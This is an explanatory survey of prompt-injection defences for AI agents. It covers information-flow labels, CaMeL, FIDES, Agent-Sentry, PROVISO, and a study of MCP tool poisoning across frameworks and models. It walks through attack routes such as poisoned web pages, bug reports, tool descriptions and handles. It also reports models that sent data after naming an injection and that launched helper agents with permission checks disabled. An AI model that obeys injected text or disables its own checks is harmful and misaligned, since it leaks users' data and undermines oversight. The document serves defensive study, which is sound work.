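When an operation combines two inputs, the label of the result is the union of their labels. If one input came from the user and the other from a web page, the result has the label {user, web page}. Under this rule, no computation removes a source. A text's label also doesn't depend on its wording, so an attacker can't change the label by rephrasing an instruction. Many systems use only two values, trusted and untrusted, and treat a result as untrusted if any of its inputs was.

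Labels can also list the people allowed to read something. When an agent combines several inputs, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Alex and Priya may read the first message, and Alex and Marco the second, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The agent therefore can't send that reply to Marco without asking. In this example, the check prevents an accidental leak rather than an attack.

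### A report and two addresses

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the March sales report to dana@example.com. The company's policy for its email tool requires the recipient's address to come only from the user, but allows the attachment to come from the company's files. The address has the label {user}, so the software sends the email.

The next day the user asks the assistant to send the report to the contact address on a supplier's website. The assistant reads the page and finds an address, which gets the label {web page}.

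| Where the address came from | Its label | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | {user} | Sends the report |
| The supplier's web page | {web page} | Stops, or asks the user |
| The name from the user, the domain from the page | {user, web page} | Stops, or asks the user |

A schema check would accept all three addresses because they are well formed. The label shows that whoever controls the page can choose who receives the report. It doesn't show that anyone has abused this power, and the supplier's address is probably genuine. A sensible policy might be to show the user the address and its source, and ask for confirmation.

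### Influence on the action and on its arguments

In the second request, the web page supplied one of the call's arguments, but the user had already decided that the assistant should send an email. Now suppose the user asks only for a summary of the page, and text on the page leads the model to email the report to someone in the user's address book. The address and the attachment are both trustworthy, so a check of the arguments alone would let the call through. The call is still wrong, because the page influenced which action the model chose.

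*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) puts one label on the tool call and a separate label on each argument. For a messaging tool, a policy can require that the decision to send and the recipient both come from trusted sources, but allow the message to include web search results.

Someone who watches which tools an agent calls may also learn a little about the confidential data it has read, even if none of that data appears in a call. Costa and colleagues' design guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers only data that flows directly into a call. They argue that preventing indirect leaks too would come close to banning outside communication once an agent has read anything confidential, which is a fair reason for choosing the narrower guarantee.

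### Why labels blur inside a model

In an ordinary program, the code shows which variables go into a result. A language model's output keeps no such record, so the only safe label for it is the union of the labels of everything the model has read.

If the assistant has the supplier's page in its context and then writes dana@example.com, the address gets the label {user, web page}, even though it is identical to the one the user typed. The model might have copied it from the request or selected it because of something on the page, and the output looks the same either way. After one web search, a strict policy would therefore block every sensitive action for the rest of the task.

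The two best-known designs of 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Simon Willison's pairing of a privileged model with a quarantined one. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), the privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment, and writes a short Python program for the task. In the supplier example, the program would fetch the page, have the quarantined model extract an address, and call the email tool with it.

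An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, the interpreter tags every value, including the quarantined model's answers, with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

The separation guarantees what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. Text on the page may determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents in a small formal language, gives the example of a program that extracts a sender's address from an email and sends a reply. An injection in the email can't change the subject or body of that reply.

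An injection could still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong address. Isolating the planner does not prevent this, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, so protection depends on the tags and the policies. Somebody has to write those policies for each tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an early review of the design for business use, adds that even a restricted form of Python is hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

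Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while keeping task performance comparable. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless tasks to succeed, and took 26.6 seconds per task. Sequeira and Iqbal were testing a competitor to their own system, and they combined AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks whose makers had reported a 0% success rate for CaMeL. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. A program written in advance suits tasks with predictable steps, but not tasks in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

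### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to keep the usual agent loop, in which the model picks one action at a time. Every message and tool result has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label. When a tool returns data whose label is more restrictive than the current context's, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The rest of the result stays visible. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, so the context stays trusted.

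In some tasks, the agent's next step depends on the content of the data. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent can have a quarantined model check the emails for a request and answer "yes" or "no", then read that answer. FIDES records a value's type as part of its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer and reject a string. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

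In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policy checks turned off and to zero with them on. Hiding data in variables was not enough by itself, because the model could still read a hidden variable and follow the injected instructions in it.

The zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company labelling its own data would have to guess where attacks might appear. The tests also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers and similar types, which the researchers found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so they provide little evidence about that part of the design.

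The policies cost a large share of completed tasks, as these results without any attack show:

| GPT-4o agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent, shown in the middle row, already operates under the policies. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Many of FIDES's failures were intended. In banking tasks, for example, the agent often has to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary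 calls that lowered the context's integrity.

A stronger model made fewer mistakes in handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and with the policies turned off it came within 6.3% of an ordinary agent. Better models can therefore complete tasks that weaker ones fail by mishandling variables, but not tasks that the policy forbids.

### Later work on both designs

Microsoft has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental feature. Developers label their data sources and declare what each tool accepts. For example, they can block a file-writing tool from running once the agent has read anything untrusted.

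Microsoft has also worked with its subsidiary GitHub to add labels to the results from GitHub's MCP server. The labels use an existing metadata field in MCP messages, so clients that don't support them can ignore them. The labels address a demonstrated attack in which a stranger's public bug report led a coding agent to copy material from a private repository into a public comment. Under the new policy, an agent that has read both untrusted and private data can't post publicly on its own. GitHub's command-line agent supports the labels experimentally, and only for selected tools on that server.

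Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap in CaMeL when several agents work together. They gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The second agent fetched the data from a database that contained an injection, which changed neither agent's plan. But the first agent then put the summary into its instructions to the third, which treated all of them as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The source of the text was lost between agents, as it is when an agent rewrites a support ticket, even though each agent kept careful records.

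Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Few of the benchmark's attacks apparently exploited the gap, so the job-applicant case is better evidence for it than these averages. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

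*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses the proof checker Isabelle/HOL to prove a security guarantee for a simple policy, which permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. Under this policy, an injection can disclose nothing that the task wouldn't disclose anyway. Withdrawing the tools any later leaves an opening. The proof covers agents that follow a plan fixed in advance and injections that each cause a single call, so it doesn't apply to the many agents whose model chooses every step.

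### Agent-Sentry

CaMeL and FIDES need people to write policies or label data. Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and Iqbal, instead learns an agent's normal behaviour from its past runs. It adds an instruction to the agent's prompt and extra fields to its tool schemas, so that with every call the model must report where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Software removes the extra fields before the tool runs. Agent-Sentry uses these reports to build a graph of how data has moved from the request and earlier results into each action.

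An action then goes through up to three checks. The first is a trained classifier that uses 17 features of the graph, such as the share of arguments from untrusted sources and whether sensitive values appear in the user's request. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous. An alternative version replaces the classifier with combinations of eleven hand-written tests. The second check compares the values in an ambiguous action with a list of recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs, and approves a known value if its source is also trusted. If the action is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request and a short excerpt of the untrusted text.

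For the main test, the researchers generated 757 user tasks for seven agents, along with thousands of rewordings, and recorded 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They also recorded 670 runs of the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They then replayed the recordings through Agent-Sentry:

| Recorded runs | First check | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
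| New tasks, held out from fitting | Classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| New tasks, held out from fitting | Rules | 95.3% | 89.3% |
| Original tasks, fitted only on new tasks | Classifier | 90.9% | 64.4% |
| Original tasks, fitted only on new tasks | Rules | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Original tasks, held out from fitting | Classifier | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Original tasks, held out from fitting | Rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
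| Original tasks, also used for fitting | Rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |

The paper's summary quotes the last row, in which the researchers tested the rules on the same runs they had used to build them. They defend this by arguing that people who write policies by hand also know the tools and data in advance. The second-to-last row is a better guide to how the system would treat new requests.

The attack figures cover only attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected agent. On the new tasks, about 3% of those still got through the version with a classifier. For Agent-Sentry, "harmless runs allowed" counts recordings that the checks let pass. CaMeL can't process recordings and had to carry out the tasks itself, so its 31.0% is not quite the same measure as Agent-Sentry's 95.1%.

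The drop from 96.4% to 64.4% is the most informative result. In most of the new tasks, the user's request contains at least one sensitive detail, such as the account to pay. Requests in the original tasks tend to be more like "pay the bill in this file", which leaves every detail to the untrusted source. A legitimate payment then has the same provenance as a fraudulent one. Provenance therefore separates attacks from honest work well only when users state the sensitive details themselves.

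Agent-Sentry adds little delay. With the classifier, only 3.1% of actions reach the language model, and the check adds an average of 0.07 seconds per run. Each run took 4.3 seconds in total, compared with 26.6 seconds for CaMeL. The version with rules sends 31% of actions to the model.

### PROVISO

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that the user and the developer decide what an agent may do and to whom, while outside data may only fill in the details. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice may supply the amount. If the invoice also contains an instruction to send the money to account C, neither the user nor the developer has authorised that recipient.

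PROVISO trains a small neural network on past outcomes to choose between the proposed action and an alternative, rather than enforcing this principle as a rule. The alternative may be a refusal or another way of doing the task. The network receives both options, the user's request and the outside data, each tagged with its role. Yan and colleagues argue that a check that can only block actions will always prevent some harmless tasks, whereas choosing between two actions doesn't have to.

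They ran every AgentDojo task twice in a simulated environment. One run used BIPIA, a defence that marks outside text in the agent's prompt and restates the task. The other used DRIFT, which plans ahead and removes suspected instructions. The network then selected which run to carry out for real.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
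| PROVISO | 87.6% | 85.4% | 0.28% |
| BIPIA alone | 84.5% | 81.3% | 0.20% |
| DRIFT alone | 84.5% | 81.0% | 0.32% |
| SecAlign (a specially trained model) | 88.7% | 83.4% | 3.46% |

These are very good results, but most of the security came from BIPIA and DRIFT, each of which stopped nearly every attack alone. Using PROVISO to choose between them gained three more completed tasks out of 97, and about four percentage points under attack. PROVISO has to run both, in an environment that the software can restore to its starting state. That is easy in a benchmark but often impossible with a live mailbox or bank account.

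The tests also give little evidence that the system works because it tracks provenance. On AgentDojo, the network receives outside data as part of each recorded run, not under a separate tag. On a benchmark of malicious add-ons for agents, removing the role tags lowered the score from 85.8 to 85.3, which could be chance. Selecting the right passages to examine mattered far more. In a controlled payment test, having the network process the evidence a second time raised the rate of correct transfers from 78.5% to 88.5%, with the greatest benefit when the outside data contradicted the user. This result supports comparing sources carefully, but not the tags in particular.

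PROVISO also did well on individual tool calls, missing one of 340 unsafe calls and blocking five of 367 harmless ones. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark but ran the rival systems as released, and they didn't test attacks adapted to PROVISO.

### Rules in code and judgements by models

In CaMeL and FIDES, ordinary code records where data came from and decides whether a call may go ahead. The models can be wrong or compromised without changing that decision, provided the labels and policies are right. Agent-Sentry's list of known values is also a fixed rule. Its classifier gives the same answer for the same graph, but it learned from examples and can misclassify an action. PROVISO's network relies entirely on learned judgement.

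Sequeira and Iqbal's best example of provenance at work depends partly on such a judgement. An injection asks an agent to email someone the user does sometimes write to. A list of approved addresses must either allow this email or block the legitimate ones. In Agent-Sentry, provenance only makes the first two checks inconclusive, and the language model then blocks the email because the user never asked for one. The researchers instead attribute the block to where the address came from.

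When that model judged every action in the new tasks by itself, it blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless runs, close to the full system's results. With a less carefully written prompt, the figures fell to 75.5% and 82.0%. The researchers regard a model as too fragile to be the main defence because it reads the attacker's text. On this evidence, the provenance checks mainly save time and reduce reliance on that one prompt.

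Both kinds of decision involve a trade-off between blocking attacks and completing tasks. Dongol notes that software which refuses every call is trivially secure, so a proof of security doesn't show that the agent remains useful. A low attack success rate doesn't show this either, unless it is reported with the share of tasks completed.

### Trusted services that hold strangers' text

A label is reliable only if the decision that assigned it was sound. Microsoft and GitHub label everything from a private repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted a customer's message into the repository. The notes on calendar events have the same problem.

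The natural reply is to label data by author or field instead of by service. FIDES can give each field of a result its own label, and an email system can often verify a sender's address. The bug-report example in Microsoft's May announcement is stricter than the GitHub labels. It marks every report as untrusted, even in a private repository, because the company doesn't control who writes the reports.

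Finer labels take more work, and developers will miss some. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. Microsoft acknowledges that the opposite default would be stricter and has asked developers whether they would accept it. It also suggests inferring labels and policies from MCP's tool annotations. This would save effort, but it would be safe only for servers the user already trusts.

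### Models that misreport a source

Agent-Sentry depends on the agent's model to report where each value came from. An injection may influence that report, so the software checks it against the text. If the model reports copying an account number from the user's request, the number has to appear there. The software also searches earlier untrusted results for the same value.

These comparisons work for names and numbers that the model copies exactly, but are much less useful for sentences it rewords or figures it calculates. Sequeira and Iqbal accept that the checks reduce but do not remove the dependence on the model's honesty, and suggest a separate system for tracking sources. CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem because their software assigns the labels, but this requires the hidden variables and extra model calls that lead them to complete fewer tasks.

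### Labels that spread too far

Because labels only accumulate, a long task tends to end with everything labeled untrusted or confidential, a problem called label creep. In Agent Framework, a single untrusted bug report in the context makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with thousands of abstract tasks and no language model. Fewer actions became restricted when there were more agents, when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when the same few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, which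 is unsurprising because the simulation had no way to remove a label.

Removing labels safely requires judging which inputs influenced each tool call. *Sightline* (2026) estimates this and keeps only the labels of those inputs. On AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-8B as the agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in that test. However, the resulting guarantee is weaker than the one it replaces because it depends on the estimate being correct.

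The other common remedy is to ask the user whenever a policy blocks a call. Dongol shows that this can fail if the user approves only the use of a tool, because an injected call can use the approval before the intended call does and send different data. Approving the exact message and recipient prevents that substitution. Frequent questions also cause the reviewer fatigue that makes pinning less effective, and some of the blocked calls will be legitimate, because real approvals and instructions also arrive in untrusted data.

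### Harm through text alone

All of these systems concentrate on tool calls, but a poisoned suggestion may do harm without one. Sequeira and Iqbal explicitly exclude attacks that change only what the agent writes, such as a false summary or a link to a fraudulent site. Costa and colleagues left such cases out of their count of successful attacks, which was zero. One of their examples is an email containing instructions for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES would send that summary to the right person, because its policy allows a message to depend on untrusted text. A stricter policy could forbid this, but the agent could not then send anyone a summary of ordinary emails.

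FIDES labels the agent's final answer, and its policies could apply there too. The software could at least show the employee with the support ticket that the advice to install a repair program was based on text from a customer. Because every honest summary of a ticket would have the same label, the label would give the employee a reason to check the download link but wouldn't help them decide whether the program is safe.

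## Whether the model or the surrounding software gives the protection

Pinning, schema validation and taint labels run in the software around an agent's model. Model developers also train models to refuse injected instructions, and people who build agents disagree about how much to rely on that training.

The argument for relying on the model is that it processes the whole text together with the user's request, so it can refuse an instruction even if the wording isn't on any list of known attacks. Its resistance is also built in, so nobody has to label data, write policies or approve descriptors, and the agent can still do tasks that a strict policy would block.

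The case for outside checks is that training only makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions, and the people who build an agent can't control how much less likely. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no provider contractually guarantees a model's resistance to injection, and that any update could change it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) therefore proposes defences that need no retraining. They verify that tool descriptors are intact, have a second model vet them, and block unusual behaviour while the agent runs. The second model could also be fooled, so a check outside the agent can still depend on a model's resistance to injection.

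### One set of attacks on 12 frameworks and 18 models

Shaikh and Montaruli's study, presented in November 2026, helps to separate the model's protection from that of the surrounding software because it ran the same attacks on the same models through different software. It compared twelve setups. Eleven were agent frameworks such as LangChain, CrewAI and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, and the twelfth was OpenAI's programming interface, used directly as a baseline. With 18 models from nine companies and 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, which the researchers ran between 22 and 24 July 2026.

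The researchers connected each agent to two MCP servers: a legitimate one with five tools for handling files and for fetching and sending data over the web, and a malicious one that supplied the poisoned tools. A shared folder held a file containing an invented secret. The user's request was always harmless, and the typical attack was designed to make the agent send the secret to a web server the researchers controlled.

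Many earlier tests counted an attack as successful if the model merely requested the attacker's tool call. Shaikh and Montaruli counted one only if the agent's software had dispatched a call that served the attack or the researchers' server had logged an incoming request. They left out 237 runs that ended in errors and 268 that they had skipped, mostly because four frameworks couldn't run GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the other 9,215 runs, or 22.9%.

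| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successful attacks | Share of all 9,215 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software dispatched a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The researchers' server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The researchers' server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Confirmed theft was therefore much rarer than the overall rate suggests. But in 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the top row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained, so not all of the 1,371 runs were near misses. In another 290 runs, the agent read the secret file without sending it anywhere, which is a step towards theft but much less serious.

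The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and the results agreed with the automatic verdicts. When they repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate moved by 0.1 percentage points, but the verdict changed for 6.5% of individual combinations. A single result for one combination is therefore weak evidence, although the averages are stable.

### The range between models

The choice of model made an enormous difference, as these results for 12 of the 18 models show:

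| Model | Successful attacks | Runs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
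| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 runs and cited the poisoned description, so much of its low rate comes from refusals. The explanation is less certain for other models, because a model that is bad at calling tools would also look resistant, and the researchers did not measure how often agents completed ordinary tasks without an attack.

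Neither a model's size nor its age predicts the results. Anthropic's newer models did far better than its older ones, whereas Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the main predictor is how much a company invests in alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend. This is plausible, but they had no measure of investment to test it with. They also warn that models may become easier to poison as they get better at following instructions, which would fit Mistral's results but not Anthropic's.

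Some of Fable 5's protection may have come from a content filter on the provider's side rather than from the model. In 68 runs, the filter returned a refusal before the model had produced any output, and the researchers excluded these runs as errors. They had no attack-free runs to compare, so they couldn't establish whether the poisoned text had triggered the filter. Even so, these refusals complicate their conclusion that all the resistance they observed came from the models. Counting every Fable 5 error as a successful attack would raise its attack success rate to 13.5%, but that is an extreme assumption, since the filter had stopped those runs.

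In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 described the instruction as a prompt injection and then made the call to send the data anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove the agent refused. Anyone reviewing its logs therefore has to check the calls as well. Software that blocked the call would have stopped the data from being sent, regardless of what the model wrote.

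### Two frameworks that did better by accident

Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was the baseline, at 25.3%, so on average the other eight gave users no more protection than having no framework. The researchers read the frameworks' source code and found that none checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model.

Some frameworks had features that resemble a defence. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but it does not examine the tool description that led to the call. Smolagents can run code in a sandbox, which limits the damage but does not keep the poisoned text away from the model.

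For a typical model, the highest and lowest rates among the nine frameworks were about ten percentage points apart, but for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was 36.5 points. The choice of framework can therefore matter for a particular model, even though no framework in this group was much safer on average.

Pydantic AI had a lower attack success rate, 16.6%, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so Pydantic AI raised an error before it contacted the model. The researchers counted these 250 runs as resisted. Without them, the rate is 123 successful attacks in 492 runs, or 25%, the same as the others'. The rule does not stop a poisoned tool with a unique name.

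For five other frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, the researchers combined the two servers' tools themselves and kept the malicious version wherever names clashed, because the frameworks' own connecting code would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. This allowed the attacks to run, but it may have removed an accidental protection that ordinary users of those frameworks have.

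The Model Context Protocol specification recommends handling name clashes differently, for example by adding a prefix that identifies the server. This reduces the risk of calling the wrong tool, but it lets both tools' descriptions into the context.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%. Its software rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed, and the researchers' server never received a request from it. The models still generated the calls, so a different configuration of AG2 might carry them out. The study doesn't show whether AG2 would also have failed to send data when the user wanted it to.

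Shaikh and Montaruli are right not to recommend either framework as a secure choice. The two accidental protections still support the case for checks outside the model, because AG2's rate stayed low across all 18 models, including those that readily obeyed injected instructions in other frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that other frameworks could adopt both mechanisms deliberately.

Software can also weaken a model's resistance. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time through smolagents, the highest rate of any framework tested. Smolagents presents tools to the model as Python code instead of the usual structured definitions, and the researchers think this bypasses refusal training that used those definitions.

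### Published attacks and last summer's models

Every model faced the same 45 scenarios, which used or extended published techniques. A low rate may therefore partly reflect exposure to similar attacks in training, a possibility that Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge and that Ye and colleagues raised about their own results. An attacker targeting one particular agent can revise an attack until it works. The study did not test this, so Fable 5's 0.4% does not show how well it would resist such an attacker.

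The study also used single requests, not long conversations, and it looked for data theft, so it did not count poisoned suggestions.

System cards, the reports developers publish on tests of their models, address part of this question. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), the model's system card gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

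*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If those scores are shares of tests passed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Each company designs its own tests, so the figures can't be used to rank different companies' models.

A persistent attacker may succeed even when each attempt is very unlikely to work. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 55% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice a long series of them, but sending another email or filing another ticket takes almost no effort.

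*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September system card, reports further improvement in the newer models' resistance to indirect injection. It also identifies a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which tends to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. An injected instruction can easily include such a claim. In fewer than one in 10,000 cases, the model also launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled. Outside checks are more dependable when the agent can't turn them off.

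Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anyone choosing a model by its resistance to injection has to repeat the comparison every few months.

### Five rejected reports

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, in effect asking them to take responsibility for these weaknesses. All four declined, for three different reasons.

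When the team behind MCP's software development kit, the code library for building clients and servers, received a report about rug pulls, it replied that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The team is right about notifications, since a malicious server can leave them out. Reviewing calls is a weaker answer, because it happens after the model has processed the changed description, and the user may not see everything in the call, as in the Cursor demonstration.

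LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as the MCP resources specify it, and that "This is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". This position has some merit, because a widely used library that edited or withheld descriptions could break working tools, and different users, such as hospitals and hobbyists, need different rules. The researchers also reported that LangChain's code silently skipped schema validation for all MCP tools, and LangChain said the code was working as intended. That answer is harder to defend, because checking a value against a declared type requires no judgement about anyone's purposes.

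Microsoft rejected a report about changes to tool schemas in its AutoGen framework, which is separate from the community-run offshoot AG2. Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. The company deepset gave a similar answer about its Haystack framework. It considers the behaviour a consequence of trusted configuration and expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, but it promised to make this clearer in its documentation.

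This reasoning suits a company that runs its own servers, but it applies much less well to a package from a public registry, because the user may know nothing about the publisher and the server can change after installation.

Shaikh and Montaruli call the overall result a "structural accountability vacuum", in which no layer takes responsibility for the agent's security. This is somewhat too broad, because the MCP team gave responsibility to the host, and Microsoft and deepset in effect gave it to whoever configures the server. The researchers also read LangChain's answers as giving it to model providers, although the words they quote don't mention model providers. More accurately, each organisation assigned the work to someone else, and nobody has to accept it. A developer who builds a host on LangChain could reasonably assume that the library validates its inputs, and a user can't vet a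 description that the host never displays.

### What official guidance asks of each party

The Model Context Protocol specification separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), and most of the requirements apply to servers. Servers must validate their inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools, and sanitise their outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a call's inputs before making it, validate results before the model receives them, and keep logs. A person should always be able to refuse a call.

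This division has the same weakness as the protocol's rules on output schemas, because the protocol mostly gives clients recommendations rather than requirements. The main exception is the rule about annotations from untrusted servers. Even there, the protocol's maintainers let each client decide how much weight to give an annotation, as the Model Context Protocol blog explained in March 2026.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision moved more of the security work to the people who run servers and clients, because the protocol no longer has sessions in which to enforce security. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a handle, a short string that the model includes in later calls. Kale warns that an injection could expose or plant a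 handle, and that whoever holds the handle could then use it as a credential.

That danger depends on how the server treats handles. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a server which authenticates its callers check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. With that check, a stolen handle is useless on its own. A server without authentication can check only that the caller has the handle, so the specification suggests making handles hard to guess and short-lived.

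The NSA's May 2026 guidance advises organisations that adopt MCP to prefer maintained servers, audit their code, keep an inventory of them and scan internal networks for unauthorised ones. It advises developers who build with MCP to validate every call against a schema and the context in which it will run, and to limit tools to the access they need. The agency also wants each tool's output treated as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review. It believes MCP's security depends on the discipline of implementers, so it would be unlikely to accept a library's claim that validation belongs elsewhere as a reason to skip it altogether.

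OWASP's entry on tool poisoning, part of a list still in beta, covers compromised tools, plugins and outputs. Its summary describes the risk but doesn't assign responsibility for preventing it. Companies have added their own advice. For example, LatticeFlow, which sells AI testing, lists a control under which publishers sign their schemas and agents verify the signatures before using the schemas.

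Microsoft's *MCP03*, named after OWASP's code for the risk, tells organisations to allow only approved tools in production, monitor what those tools do, and block network connections to unapproved destinations. Blocking connections doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. It would have stopped the transfers to an unknown web address in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but it would not stop an agent from passing data to the malicious server itself if the organisation had approved it.

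### When a descriptor changes

The official advice is least detailed on what should happen after a server changes a tool that someone has already approved. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol specification forbids servers from changing their set of tools as a side effect of other requests. This seems to rule out the delayed switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but only for servers that obey the rules. The specification's rules on tools do not require a client to ask for approval again after a tool changes.

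The NSA describes the lack of renewed approval as a weakness of many MCP implementations, but it does not recommend requiring new approval when a tool's description changes. Microsoft, by contrast, says that any change to a tool's description or behaviour should trigger a review. This is compatible with its rejection of the AutoGen report, because it expects the organisation to do the review through a registry of approved tools. A small team that installs AutoGen without such a registry has neither that review nor a check in AutoGen itself.

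None of the twelve frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study compares a tool's description with an earlier version. The frameworks fetch the list of tools at most once per session, so a new description can take effect the next time the agent starts, with no warning to the user. Finished applications such as Claude Desktop or Cursor may add checks that a study of frameworks would not detect. A developer who builds directly on one of these frameworks has to add pinning or put a separate program in front of the server.

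Shaikh and Montaruli want the protocol to support pinning. They also propose a field that would mark text as description or instruction. This would help less than pinning, since a malicious server would fill in the field itself.

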